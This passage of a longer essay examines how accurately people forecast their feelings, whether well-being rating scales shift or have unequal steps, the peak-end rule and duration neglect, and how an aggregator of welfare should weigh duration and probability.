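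Wilson and Gilbert offered focalism as another explanation for the experiments. Focalism is the habit of concentrating on one event and forgetting whatever else will be happening. Someone who expects an election to dominate her week may well read a question about her week as a question about the election. The extra questions about the grade could have worked by reducing that focus.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, replied that general questions after a delay still produced the largest errors under most of Wilson and Gilbert's coding. They rejected some of the remaining coding as selective. For example, Wilson and Gilbert had counted a spring holiday as a good event for predictions of pleasant feelings and a bad one for predictions of unpleasant feelings, but did so for no other event. On focalism, they noted that students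 who thought the election important were no more likely to misread the question, and that the extra questions did not lead students to expect to think less about their grade.

A new experiment examined what should count as "straight after". Forecasters read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article. Their average prediction was 4.92 out of 9. People who read the article averaged 4.33 if they gave their rating immediately, 3.41 if they first answered two questions about the writing, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video. The difference between 4.92 and 4.33 was not statistically significant, but it was in the direction Wilson and Gilbert would expect.

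Neither side has settled how accurately people predict a feeling at its strongest. The estimated error for feelings about an event right after it happens rests on only seven studies, and it changes from none to moderate when a few of them are reclassified. The wording experiments are better evidence because they kept the event the same. They make it hard to deny that the usual procedure inflates the error, though Levine and colleagues accept that clarifying the question did not remove the error entirely.

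Later work has mostly kept the distinction between how intense a feeling is and how much of a person's time it takes up. In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) followed 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 US citizens after the 2016 election. People predicted the intensity of their emotions better than how often they would feel them or how the event would affect their mood, and the error about mood grew over time. In *Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023), voters said they had relied more on forecasts of intensity, the kind people make best, than on forecasts of frequency or duration. An aggregator also needs forecasts of frequency and duration to add up welfare.

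Forecasts of emotional intensity can be accurate years ahead. Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016), in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, surveyed 202 American adults in 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2011. In the first three surveys, people predicted how strongly they would feel sadness, fear and anger about the attacks at roughly the time of the next survey. On a 5-point scale, they underestimated intensity by 0.13 points over one year, showed no clear error over two, and overestimated it by 0.16 points over seven. They also correctly predicted that their anger would outlast their fear.

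The respondents already knew how the attacks felt, which a forecaster usually doesn't, and only about a tenth of those who answered the first survey completed all four. The study is evidence that people know how a feeling fades, but because everyone rated the same event, it doesn't show whether they would overestimate how bad a larger attack feels.

### Do people change their scales?

Rescaling may also help explain trends in whole countries over decades. In Japan and many other countries, average well-being ratings stayed roughly level while incomes rose, which economists call the Easterlin paradox. Perhaps people's aspirations rose along with their incomes, so that they feel no better (the "hedonic treadmill"). Or perhaps they do feel better but now rate their well-being more strictly. Prati and Senik point out that either process would produce the same series of ratings.

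To get further, they use memory. Suppose a man rates his life 6 this year, having also rated it 6 last year, but now says that last year was a 5. If he remembers last year correctly, a feeling he used to call 6 is one he now calls 5. There are two ways to correct for this:

- If only the top of his scale has moved, each point now covers 6/5 = 1.2 times as much feeling as before, and his present satisfaction is 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 on last year's scale.
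- If the whole scale has moved up by a point, his present satisfaction is 6 + 1 = 7.

With corrections like these, Prati and Senik find that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. People in Ukraine reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but their corrected scores fell sharply. In surveys that follow the same people over time, life events explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in corrected scores as in raw ones, which suggests that the correction removes some noise.

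The method depends on what the man remembers. Richard Easterlin, after whom the paradox is named, thought that people asked about their past happiness recall their past circumstances and judge them by today's standards. In that case the man says 5 because he earned less last year, and the correction creates an improvement he never felt. Prati and Senik also have to assume that memory errors are the same on average however far back people look. They do not try to measure how much of the flat trend comes from rescaling and how much from the treadmill.

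Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, uses life events to measure how far the rating scale has stretched. If losing a job or a spouse hurts as much as before, but each point on the scale covers more feeling, the recorded drop in life satisfaction should shrink. In about 650,000 observations from Germany between 1991 and 2022, the average effect of five events shrank by about 35 percent. If the feelings themselves were constant, each point would now cover about 1.5 times as much feeling (1/0.65), the same stretch as Beth's. Harrison allows for people's age and for how common each event was, but the feelings may still have changed for other reasons. Separation, for example, may have become easier to bear.

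Older methods have their own difficulties. With anchoring vignettes, people rate the life of an invented person, and researchers treat differences between the ratings as differences in scale use. Harrison notes that such studies usually find modest rescaling, but they assume that people understand the story in the same way and rate it on the same scale they use for themselves. Other researchers ask people to rate something measurable, such as the brightness of a light. Old surveys rarely contain either kind of question.

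*Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses behaviour as another check. It argues that if the scale has stretched, the link between people's reported happiness and their later life decisions should have weakened. As its title indicates, the post argues against a hidden rise in happiness, so this test and Harrison's support different conclusions.

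German respondents took three decades to stretch their scales by half, if they stretched them at all. For stretching to explain the flat ratings, a lottery prize would have to have the same effect in a minute. That seems unlikely for a scale that covers a whole life, but more plausible for one that someone has just made up for a single raffle.

### Are the steps equal?

Even on a fixed scale, the step from 3 to 4 may cover more feeling than the step from 7 to 8. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to show how they had spaced the numbers from 0 to 10 when rating their life satisfaction. Each person moved sliders along a line until the gaps looked right. The researchers then scored the unevenness of the gaps from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which one step covers the whole range.

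The average score was 0.17. About 36 percent of people said they had meant all the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods gave similar results. When people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then stated it in ordinary units, the score was 0.14.

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 economics papers on well-being to see which results would hold if the points on the rating scale were spaced differently. If ratings only rank feelings, about 60 percent of the 28,522 estimates could be reversed in direction by some choice of spacing. With spacing about as uneven as people's own, the figure falls to 25 percent, and almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers emphasized could be reversed. Ratios were much more sensitive to the spacing. For instance, the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied substantially even under plausible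 spacings.

This supports the assumption of equal steps, at least for life satisfaction. It does not help with Ana and Beth, whose scales each have equal steps, because a step on Ana's scale is a different size from a step on Beth's.

### What survives if ratings only rank feelings

An ordinal reading of ratings accepts only their order, so an 8 is better than a 7 by some unknown amount. A cardinal reading also treats equal differences in ratings as equal differences in feeling. Suppose first that everyone uses the same scale. For two groups of winners, the difference in average happiness is then

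difference = Σₖ gₖ × (share of large-prize winners above k − share of small-prize winners above k)

where gₖ is the amount of feeling between rating k and the next one up. Kaiser and Lepinteur use a more general version of this. The gaps are unknown, but none of them is negative. If the large prize puts at least as many winners above every rating, and more above some, the difference is positive whatever the gaps are.

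The spacing between points on the scale matters when one group has a larger share of people above some ratings but a smaller share above others. Suppose everyone who wins 100 dollars answers 7, while half the winners of 1,000 dollars answer 5 and half answer 10. The larger prize has the higher average rating, 7.5. But if going from 5 to 7 is a bigger increase in feeling than going from 7 to 10, the smaller prize brings more happiness on average. Changing the spacing wouldn't change the order of the medians, but medians are little use for adding up welfare because they ignore how strongly people above and below the middle feel.

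Comparing the slopes of forecasters and experiencers is harder because it means comparing two differences, but the order of the ratings is sometimes enough. In the invented lottery, forecasts went from 3.0 to 9.0 and reports from 7.0 to 7.6. Since the second range lies inside the first, no spacing of the scale points can make it wider. This holds exactly for medians, but for averages one would have to check the full set of answers. The general reports in the exam study also lie inside the forecasts, and so do the ratings for 80 and 240 sales of the book of poems. Between no sales and 80, however, the two groups' ranges only overlap, so the claim that students who saw one figure were more sensitive there needs some assumption about spacing.

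| Claim, if everyone shares one scale | Is order enough? |
|---|---|
| Winners of 1,000 dollars are happier than winners of 100 | Yes, if the larger prize puts at least as many people above every rating |
| Forecasters are more sensitive than experiencers | Yes, if the experiencers' range lies inside the forecasters' |
| Forecasters are ten times as sensitive | No, this needs equal steps |
| Two small prizes bring more happiness than one large prize | Not in general; adding also needs a true zero |

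To see how much uneven steps might matter, suppose they are about as uneven as Kaiser and Lepinteur's average, with the step from 7 to 8 worth 2.5 points and each of the other nine worth 0.83. If every winner of 100 dollars answered 7, and the winners of 1,000 answered either 7 or 8, the experiencers' difference between the prizes grows from 0.6 points to 1.5. The forecasters' difference becomes 6.7, which makes them about 4.4 times as sensitive as the experiencers instead of ten times. By the experiencers' ratings, two small prizes still add up to more than one large one, 11.7 points against 7.3.

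It is a bigger problem if the two groups of winners use different scales. If winners of 1,000 dollars stretch their scale as Beth did, their average of 7.6 equals 11.4 on the scale of the small-prize winners, who average 7.0. The difference between the prizes then grows from 0.6 to 4.4, nearly three quarters of the difference the forecasters expected. Two small prizes would still add up to more than one large prize, 14.0 to 11.4, but they would add up to less if the stretch were greater than 1.84.

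An aggregator should therefore worry less about whether the steps are equal than about whether the people it compares are using the same scale. It could ask both groups of winners to rate the same thing, such as finding a dollar in the street. If the winners of 1,000 dollars rated it lower, they might have stretched their scale, or a dollar might really please them less than it did before they won. Asking them to rate the brightness of a light avoids that problem, provided that people who stretch their scale for feelings also stretch their scale for brightness.

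## Does experience neglect duration, or does only memory?

Most of the ratings so far described a single moment, such as the one just after winning a prize. An operation or a holiday lasts longer, and people can rate it either moment by moment or as a whole once it is over. Psychologists who collected both kinds of rating for the same episodes found that length had almost no effect on the overall ratings. This duration neglect occurs only when people sum up the episode, so an aggregator should not take it as a sign that length matters little to their welfare.

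Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman (1993) showed people sixteen short films without a plot. Half were pleasant, such as views of a coral reef, and half were unpleasant, such as an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes, and each viewer saw short versions of half the films and long versions of the rest. Viewers moved a knob to show how they felt from second to second, and then rated each film as a whole. As Kahneman and colleagues report, two moments were enough to predict these overall ratings fairly well:

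overall rating ≈ (most intense moment + final moment) / 2

The overall ratings of the films fit the peak-end rule. They correlated with the peak-end average at .77 for pleasant films and .69 for unpleasant ones. After allowing for the peak and the end, their correlation with film length was only .06 for the pleasant films and −.02 for the unpleasant ones.

Viewers might interpret a question about overall discomfort as asking about their worst discomfort. So in a second experiment, the researchers asked viewers to help choose films for a video that would cause future audiences as little unpleasantness as possible overall. Two minutes of amputation footage would add more unpleasantness than 45 seconds, but the length of the films had no effect on the viewers' rankings.

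Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern among hospital patients in Toronto having colonoscopies. Patients reported their discomfort every minute and later rated the total amount of pain. Their ratings had a correlation of .67 with the peak-end average but only .03 with the length of the procedure, although length varied a great deal (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13). One patient's examination took 8 minutes and stopped at a painful moment, while another's took 24 minutes and ended much less painfully. Most people who look at the two records think the second patient had the worse experience, but the first patient gave the worse rating. The doctors neglected length too, since their opinions on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of only .05 with how long the procedure had lasted.

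In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried to use this pattern to improve patients' memories. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary examination or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients in the extended group rated their pain in the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the ordinary group. Afterwards, they rated their total discomfort at 4.4, against 4.9 in the ordinary group.

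Patients in the extended group remembered less pain, but the recorded figures do not quite show that they had more of it. Their examinations lasted 27.6 minutes on average, against 26.8 in the ordinary group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their average pain was 3.5, against 3.7. Multiplying length by average pain gives about 97 pain-minutes for the extended group and 99 for the ordinary one. The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory, but weaker evidence that people will accept more pain in exchange.

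In the same trial, the correlation between a patient's average pain and the length of the procedure was .01, so a minute of a long examination hurt about as much as a minute of a short one. Patients who had long examinations therefore had more pain in total, and their minute-by-minute reports recorded it. But the correlation between patients' ratings afterwards and the length of the procedure was only .10.

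### Choosing the longer pain

In the best-known experiment on duration neglect, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C. Most students still found this painful, though less so. When they had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 students (69 percent) chose the longer one. In a second experiment, which left out the first one's moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people also chose the longer trial.

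For the 21 students who clearly felt the change, average pain on a scale from 0 to 14 was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. For simplicity, suppose pain stays at 8.5 for the whole first minute and then falls evenly to 4.4.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| First 60 seconds | 8.5 × 60 = 510 | 8.5 × 60 = 510 |
| Last 30 seconds | – | 6.45 × 30 = 193.5 |
| Total, in pain-seconds | 510 | 703.5 |
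| Average pain | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Peak-end average | 8.5 | (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 |

The long trial contains 38 percent more pain, but its peak-end average is 24 percent lower. Of these 21 students, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 hardly noticed the warmer water, so for them the two trials had about the same peak and end, and they split five to six.

Uneven steps on the pain scale would change the size of the totals but not their order. The long trial includes everything in the short one plus another half minute, so its total pain must be greater as long as a rating of 4.4 still means some pain.

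Losing track of time doesn't fully explain the students' choices. Seventeen correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, nine noticed no difference, and six thought it had been shorter. Their choices correlated only .16 with these judgments, compared with .80 with their judgments of overall discomfort. After comparing the lengths, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone who chose the long trial would have kept his hand in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds.

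People seem to neglect duration when they reduce an episode to one overall judgment, even if they don't have to rely on memory. In an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, people read a list of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes. With the whole list in front of them, they judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the first is the second with five more minutes of discomfort.

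When people chose between two such records side by side, they almost always preferred the one with less pain. This is the reverse of what happened with the book of poems. Comparing options can make people overrate a difference they would barely feel, but it can also remind them of one that adds to the total, such as another half minute of pain.

### When people do count the minutes

Later research has largely confirmed the peak-end rule. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found a correlation of .58 between the peak-end average and overall ratings, and practically no effect of duration. *Affective integration in climate change communication* reviews more recent experiments, which found peak or end effects with pictures, smells and demanding memory tasks.

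However, Alaybek and colleagues also found that the plain average of all the moments predicted people's ratings about as well as the peak and the end did. The cold-water experiment cannot separate the two, because the long trial also has a lower average. If an overall rating is close to an average, an aggregator can account for duration by multiplying the rating by the episode's length. Kahneman and colleagues similarly suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. If people answered with the peak-end average instead, the correction would be only partial. In the cold-water example, it gives 8.5 × 60 = 510 for the short trial and 6.45 × 90 = 580 for the long one, which ranks the trials correctly but counts only about a third of the extra pain.

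The peak-end rule works less well in some conditions. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in which peaks and ends predicted ratings soon after an event, but the link weakened between three and seven weeks later, as people relied more on what they knew about such events in general. It also describes a study of whole days in three national samples. The best predictor of how people rated a day was their average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Since most people are awake for about the same number of hours each day, ranking days by this average is almost the same as ranking them by total feeling.

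The psychologists Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein doubt that duration neglect causes much trouble in practice. They made their case in *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?* (2000), then wrote a reply to it with Kahneman, *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000), which lists where the three agree and disagree. All three accept that people take length into account when something draws attention to it. Someone choosing between a five-day cruise in first class and a two-week cruise in tourist class will weigh the extra days against the better cabin. With labour pain or commuting, length may be the main thing people remember. They also agree that the cold-water result alone does not prove that people give length no weight, since a student could give it a little weight and still care more about the better ending.

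Ariely and Loewenstein argue that it usually makes sense to remember how an experience felt without mixing in its length. Suppose a dentist's drilling hurt at 5 out of 10 for twenty minutes, and the next appointment will take ten minutes. The patient needs to remember the 5. If she remembered only the total of 100 pain-minutes, she would have to divide it by twenty and then multiply by ten to predict the next total. They say neglecting length leads to bad choices only if people don't know how long the next experience will last, cannot control its length, and can expect it to last about as long as the previous one. They think the three conditions rarely hold together.

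This is a good defence of how people store experiences, but it isn't a reason to leave length out of the total. The patient's rating of 5 is useful because she will combine it with the length of the next appointment. An aggregator that uses her rating also has to combine it with how long the experience lasts.

Kahneman disagrees with Ariely and Loewenstein about how often people consider duration without being prompted. He says people normally live through events one at a time and later choose what they remember liking, with nothing to remind them of length. He cites a study in which 89 colonoscopy patients were asked, about a month later, whether they would choose another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray. The correlation between their choices and the length of their procedure was .01. Ariely and Loewenstein reply that the choice was hypothetical and that 83 percent of the patients in the study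 had received drugs, some of which distort the sense of time. Kahneman answers that the drugs cannot have dulled the experience that much, because the patients' worst pain averaged 7.7 out of 10 and someone asked them about it every minute.

Whoever is right about the patients, an aggregator should not count a forecaster as mistaken merely because she expects length to matter. If she predicts that a 24-minute examination will be worse than an 8-minute one, she may be right about the total pain, even though patients would rate the two almost the same afterwards. The people who expected the odds of winning a cookie to affect their enjoyment of it are a different case, because they were wrong about the feeling itself.

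### From moments to a total

In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues give axioms that imply episodes should be ranked by adding up their moments. They describe each episode by a profile f, where f(t) is the instant utility at time t. In the table, f ⊕ g means f followed by g, 0 is a stretch of neutral feeling, f ≽ g means f has at least as much total utility as g, and f ~ g means their total utility is equal.

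| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral additions | Adding time that feels neither good nor bad changes nothing | f ⊕ 0 ~ f ~ 0 ⊕ f |
| Monotonicity | Improving some moments never makes the episode worse | If f(t) ≥ g(t) at every t, then f ≽ g |
| Separability | If one part is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after | If f ≽ g, then f ⊕ h ≽ g ⊕ h and h ⊕ f ≽ h ⊕ g |
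| Cardinality | Adding the same amount of feeling to two episodes, for equally long, keeps their order | If f ≽ g, then f + c ≽ g + c |

The first two axioms are enough to show what is wrong with choosing the longer cold-water trial:

short ~ short ⊕ 0 ≽ short ⊕ (30 seconds of pain) = long

Adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial leaves it equally good, and replacing those seconds with pain cannot improve it. Separability implies that the replacement makes the trial strictly worse, so the axioms also rank twenty minutes of constant toothache below ten minutes of it.

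The full theorem takes a few more steps:

1. Divide the time into equal slots, with a constant feeling in each. Because of separability, the ranking of feelings in some slots does not depend on what happens in the others. A result by the economist W. M. Gorman then shows that the ranking must follow a sum, V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), where xᵢ is the feeling in slot i.
2. By the axiom about neutral additions, a feeling followed by neutral slots is worth the same as that feeling preceded by neutral slots. Every slot must therefore have the same function V.
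3. Write V(x) as the length of a slot times v(x), and make the slots shorter and shorter. With an assumption of continuity, the sum becomes an integral.

The result is that total utility ranks episodes by

U(f) = ∫ v(f(t)) dt

where v(0) = 0 and v never falls as feelings improve. If the cardinality axiom also holds, v is a straight line and we can add up the instant utilities just as they are.

The function v is useful when the steps on a scale are uneven. Suppose someone considers one minute of pain at 8 to be as bad as three minutes at 4. Then v(−8) is three times v(−4), so a minute at 8 counts three times as much as a minute at 4, rather than twice as much. Duration can measure intensity because a minute is equally long at every point on the scale. Such judgments are best made with the two lengths side by side, since people who judge one episode at a time tend to ignore its length.

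The peak-end rule conflicts with the first axiom. If we added 30 neutral seconds to the short trial and counted them as part of the episode, its final rating would be 0 and its peak-end average would drop from 8.5 to 4.25. But adding neutral time surely doesn't halve the badness of a minute's pain. In practice people treat the trial as finished when the hand comes out of the water, so a peak-end rating depends on when they think the episode ends. The integral is the same whichever endpoint they choose, provided the time left out is neutral.

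The theorem ranks episodes for one person. Adding totals across people, as an aggregator does, also requires the totals to be additive, so that two identical toothaches in a row count exactly twice as much as one. Kahneman and colleagues treat this as a further axiom.

### Can we add up feelings from different times?

The mathematics is sound, so critics have to reject one of the assumptions. Read, for example, questions whether the recorded profile is complete. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. A defender can accept this and ask for a better measure, such as a rating of how good or bad the patient feels overall. If the aim is just to compare two ways of doing the examination, the missing feelings matter only if they differ between the two.

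Read's other worry is that episodes affect the rest of a person's life. He had a painful colonoscopy as a student, and remembering it still makes him double up in fear. The reply is to keep recording, because his fear years later is itself a painful moment and belongs in the total for whatever caused it. Read sees that this leads to a record of the whole life. Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 imagined a machine for measuring pleasure, wanted to carry the sum into the "infinitely future time". No aggregator will ever have such a record, but to compare two options it needs only the moments that would differ between them, though even those are hard to obtain.

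Separability seems to fail for ordinary activities, because their order can change how much someone enjoys them. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, imagines John, whose enjoyment is 6 during a football match and 7 during the beer afterwards, for a total of 13. If he has the beer first, his enjoyment is 5 during the beer and −3 during the match, because he feels ill on the pitch, for a total of 2.

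Kahneman and colleagues would answer that the axiom is about feelings, and John's feelings differ in the two cases. Under the axiom, a 6 followed by a 7 is worth the same as a 7 followed by a 6, but football followed by beer need not be worth the same as beer followed by football. Mitrouchev finds this unsatisfying and proposes limiting the axiom to episodes far enough apart not to affect each other. The limit seems unnecessary, because the totals of 13 and 2 already reflect everything that changed. His example does show that an aggregator cannot simply add standard values for a beer and a football match. It has to measure, or at least predict, how each will feel in the order they happen.

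Mitrouchev also questions whether every moment should have the same weight. Suppose a man feels −2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening, and he cares more about his evenings. If that is because evenings feel better, the 7 already includes it. If he gives evenings extra weight for no reason, he resembles the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. That man would choose agony on a Tuesday over much milder pain on a Wednesday, which Parfit considers irrational. Mitrouchev wonders whether people always need reasons for such preferences. But even if evenings count double, a two-hour evening would still count twice as much as an equally pleasant one-hour evening.

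Economists more often give extra weight to the near future. Kahneman and colleagues think this makes sense only from the standpoint of someone making a decision, to whom today matters more than next year. Total utility isn't measured from that standpoint, since a toothache next year will hurt as much as one today. Discounting later experience would also favour habits that bring quick pleasure and later harm.

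### The shape of a life

The philosopher David Velleman raises a deeper objection in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). He describes one life that begins with deprivation and setbacks and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins blissfully and ends in misery. He thinks most people would say the improving life is better, even if both contain the same amount of momentary well-being. If they are right, the value of a life is not the sum of its momentary well-being.

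A defender may suspect that people don't imagine equal sums. Someone whose life is improving usually has hope and later pride, and it takes some effort to picture other misfortunes exactly cancelling these out. Velleman rejects a version of this reply because he thinks people would defend their preference by saying that improvement is better in itself.

The experiments suggest another reply, that people may prefer an improving life out of the same habit that made them think better of the series 2-5-8-4 than of 2-5-8, because it ended well. This cannot explain Velleman's example of two marriages. In one life, ten troubled years of marriage lead to divorce and a happy second marriage. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness with the same partner, and the couple come to see their early troubles as its foundation. The good and bad moments come in the same order in both lives, so the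 peaks and the ends are the same. Velleman thinks the second life may still be better because its bad years were not wasted.

Some philosophers, including the author of a later book chapter also titled *Well-Being and Time*, think the story of a life counts only through its effect on experience. On this view, the second couple are better off only if seeing their troubles as worthwhile makes them feel better at some point. *When the Shape of a Life Matters* argues that one kind of shape can be good or bad for a person at particular moments. If so, it could be included in the sum. Kahneman and colleagues, who do not claim that feelings are all that matters, can also concede the point without giving up the theorem.

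The dispute matters less than it may seem to for most of an aggregator's work. Velleman's argument is about the order and meaning of events in a life, and it doesn't support counting the pain of a 24-minute examination the same as that of an 8-minute one.

### Memories are experiences too

Good memories can be part of the sum of moments, because whenever a memory pleases or hurts someone, it affects how that person feels at that moment. The sum can therefore account for the fact that memories outlast experiences, which someone might give as a reason to create good memories even if that means some extra pain. Mitrouchev notes that Kahneman himself later came to think that people care more about being satisfied with their lives than about how they feel from moment to moment.

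Read distinguishes between how good people judge an experience to have been and what they feel when they remember it. He retells Kahneman's story of a man who enjoyed a recording of a symphony until a terrible screech at the very end, and who said the screech had ruined the whole experience. That judgment was wrong, because he had already enjoyed the music. But if he is annoyed every time he thinks about it, the annoyance is real and we should count it.

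The longer cold-water trial adds 193.5 pain-seconds, but a less painful memory could make up for this if the student recalled the trial for long enough. Suppose that recalling a trial hurts a tenth as much as its peak-end average. The pain of recall is then 0.85 for the short trial and 0.645 for the long one, a difference of 0.205 points. The student would have to spend 193.5 / 0.205 ≈ 944 seconds, or about 16 minutes, recalling the long trial to offset its extra pain. Someone is unlikely to spend that long remembering a hand in cold water, but could quite possibly spend that long remembering a traumatic birth or a frightening operation.

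A memory can also affect what people do. If patients rate their pain at 1.7 during the three extra minutes of the extended colonoscopy, the extension adds about five pain-minutes to the roughly 99 the procedure already causes. But it may make patients more willing to return for an examination that can catch cancer early. In the trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, 53 percent of the extended group returned, against 48 percent of the ordinary group. That difference could be due to chance, but after adjusting for patients' medical histories, the reasons for the examination and the doctors' findings, the researchers found that the odds of returning were 41 percent higher in the extended group (p = .038). If even a small part of that effect is real, the extra pain could be well worth it.

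Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that a doctor who secretly adds pain with no immediate medical benefit fails to respect patients' autonomy, because patients would consider the extra pain important enough to be told about. Telling them might weaken the effect on their memory, though nobody has tested this. Asking patients does not settle the matter, because their answer may depend on when the doctor asks. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree beforehand to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, but that most who had been through both the shorter and the longer procedure would choose the longer one again.

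## How should probability count if winners do not feel the odds?

An aggregator should weight each outcome by its probability whether or not winners feel the odds. In most experiments by Buechel and colleagues, people who had beaten long odds were about as happy as people who had been almost sure to win. Their ratings measure how winning feels, so the aggregator still needs the probabilities to account for how often it happens.

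Probability can affect a ticket holder's welfare in three ways. If her chance of winning is p, then

expected happiness = B(p) + p × W(p) + (1 − p) × L(p)

B(p) is the hope or dread she feels before the draw. W(p) and L(p) are how winning and losing feel to someone whose chance of winning was p. If surprise matters, both change with p. W(p) is weighted by p and L(p) by 1 − p, the chances of winning and losing. B(p) has no weight because she feels it whatever the outcome.

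When winners are equally happy at all odds, W(p) is the same for every p. This does not change the weights, so better odds still produce more happy winners.

### Expected happiness for winners and losers

Everyone won in five of Buechel and colleagues' six experiments, so only Experiment 2 has the losers' ratings that this sum requires. In that experiment, 372 students each picked one of ten envelopes for a chance to win 3 dollars. Buechel and colleagues told half of them that two envelopes held a winning ticket and the other half that eight did, when in fact five did. Forecasters predicted how they would feel if they won or if they lost, and experiencers rated their happiness after seeing the result. The scale ran from −100 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy).

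| | Stated chance 20% | Stated chance 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Winning, forecast | 61.15 | 45.78 |
| Losing, forecast | −9.85 | −27.21 |
| Winning, report | 60.50 | 60.64 |
| Losing, report | −14.75 | −9.30 |
| Expected happiness from forecasts | 4.4 | 31.2 |
| Expected happiness from reports | 0.3 | 46.7 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. For example, the reports give 0.2 × 60.50 + 0.8 × (−14.75) = 0.3 at the lower odds and 0.8 × 60.64 + 0.2 × (−9.30) = 46.7 at the higher odds.

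Raising the chance of winning from 20 to 80 percent therefore adds about 27 points to expected happiness using the forecasts and 46 using the reports. Expected happiness is more sensitive to probability when calculated from the experiencers' ratings, even though they hardly felt the odds. Forecasters thought better odds would make a win less thrilling and a loss more painful, which offset part of the benefit of winning more often. If the organisers had to give up something worth 35 points per person to improve the odds this much, they should refuse if they go by the forecasts and accept if they go by the reports.

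The result is less secure than it looks in the table. Forecasters and experiencers differed in sensitivity to a statistically significant degree when winners and losers were combined (p = .01), but only marginally in each group alone (p = .07 for both). The 19-point difference between the two increases has a margin of error of about 17 points, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads.

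The sum also assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Uneven steps could make the difference between forecasts and reports larger or smaller, but it's harder for them to reverse the rise in the reports. If winners give the same spread of answers at both odds, and losers do too, more winners raise the total on any spacing that puts winners above losers. The comparison doesn't need a true zero, because the chances add up to one in both lotteries, so moving the zero would change both totals equally.

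The students may not have believed the odds either. When the researchers asked at the end how likely winning had been, from 1 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely), the answers averaged 42 when the stated chance was 20 percent and 61 when it was 80 percent. Knowing the result may have affected these answers, because winners gave higher ones than losers. If we still treat the answers as percentages and use them as weights, expected happiness falls from 20.1 to 17.4 on the forecasts and rises from 17.0 to 33.5 on the reports. The reports are still more favourable to better odds than the forecasts are, but the totals depend heavily on whose probabilities we use.

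### When winners do feel the odds

Other researchers have found that experience does respond to odds. In *Decision Affect Theory* (1997), Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues showed 67 students a long series of gambles as pie charts. A pointer spun and stopped on an outcome, and the student rated how it felt from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). Winning 56.70 dollars scored 46 on average when the chance had been 9 percent and 36 when it had been 94 percent. Losing the same amount scored −45 when it was unlikely and −35 when it was likely. An unexpected win of 5.40 dollars felt better than an expected win of 9.70.

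Buechel and colleagues attribute the difference to comparison, because these students saw many different odds and their own participants saw only one set. The words "elated" and "disappointed" may have added to the effect because, unlike "happy" and "unhappy", they suggest a comparison with what one expected. The payment limit may have added to it too. The students knew they could take home at most 8 dollars in total, so a win of 56.70 was more like a score than a payment.

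Suppose, though, that people always feel the odds. Mellers and colleagues' theory implies that the effect on expected happiness would still be small. For a gamble with two outcomes, we can write a simple version of it as

W(p) = w + (1 − p) × e

L(p) = l − p × d

where w and l are how winning and losing would feel without any surprise, e is the elation of getting the better outcome and d is the disappointment of getting the worse one. A win is more elating the less likely it was, and a loss is more disappointing the likelier the win was. Multiplying each feeling by its chance gives

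p × W(p) + (1 − p) × L(p) = p × w + (1 − p) × l + p(1 − p)(e − d)

If elation and disappointment are equally strong, the last term is zero, so surprise does not affect the sum. At long odds, the strong elation of a few winners is exactly offset by the mild disappointment of many losers.

In a second experiment with 47 people, Mellers and colleagues estimated e at 29 and d at 41, in units that put winning 32 dollars at 32 and losing 32 dollars at −32. Surprise therefore lowers the expected total slightly, by at most (41 − 29) / 4 = 3 units, which happens at even odds. The difference between winning and losing is 64 units, so an aggregator would make a much larger mistake by ignoring the weights than by ignoring surprise.

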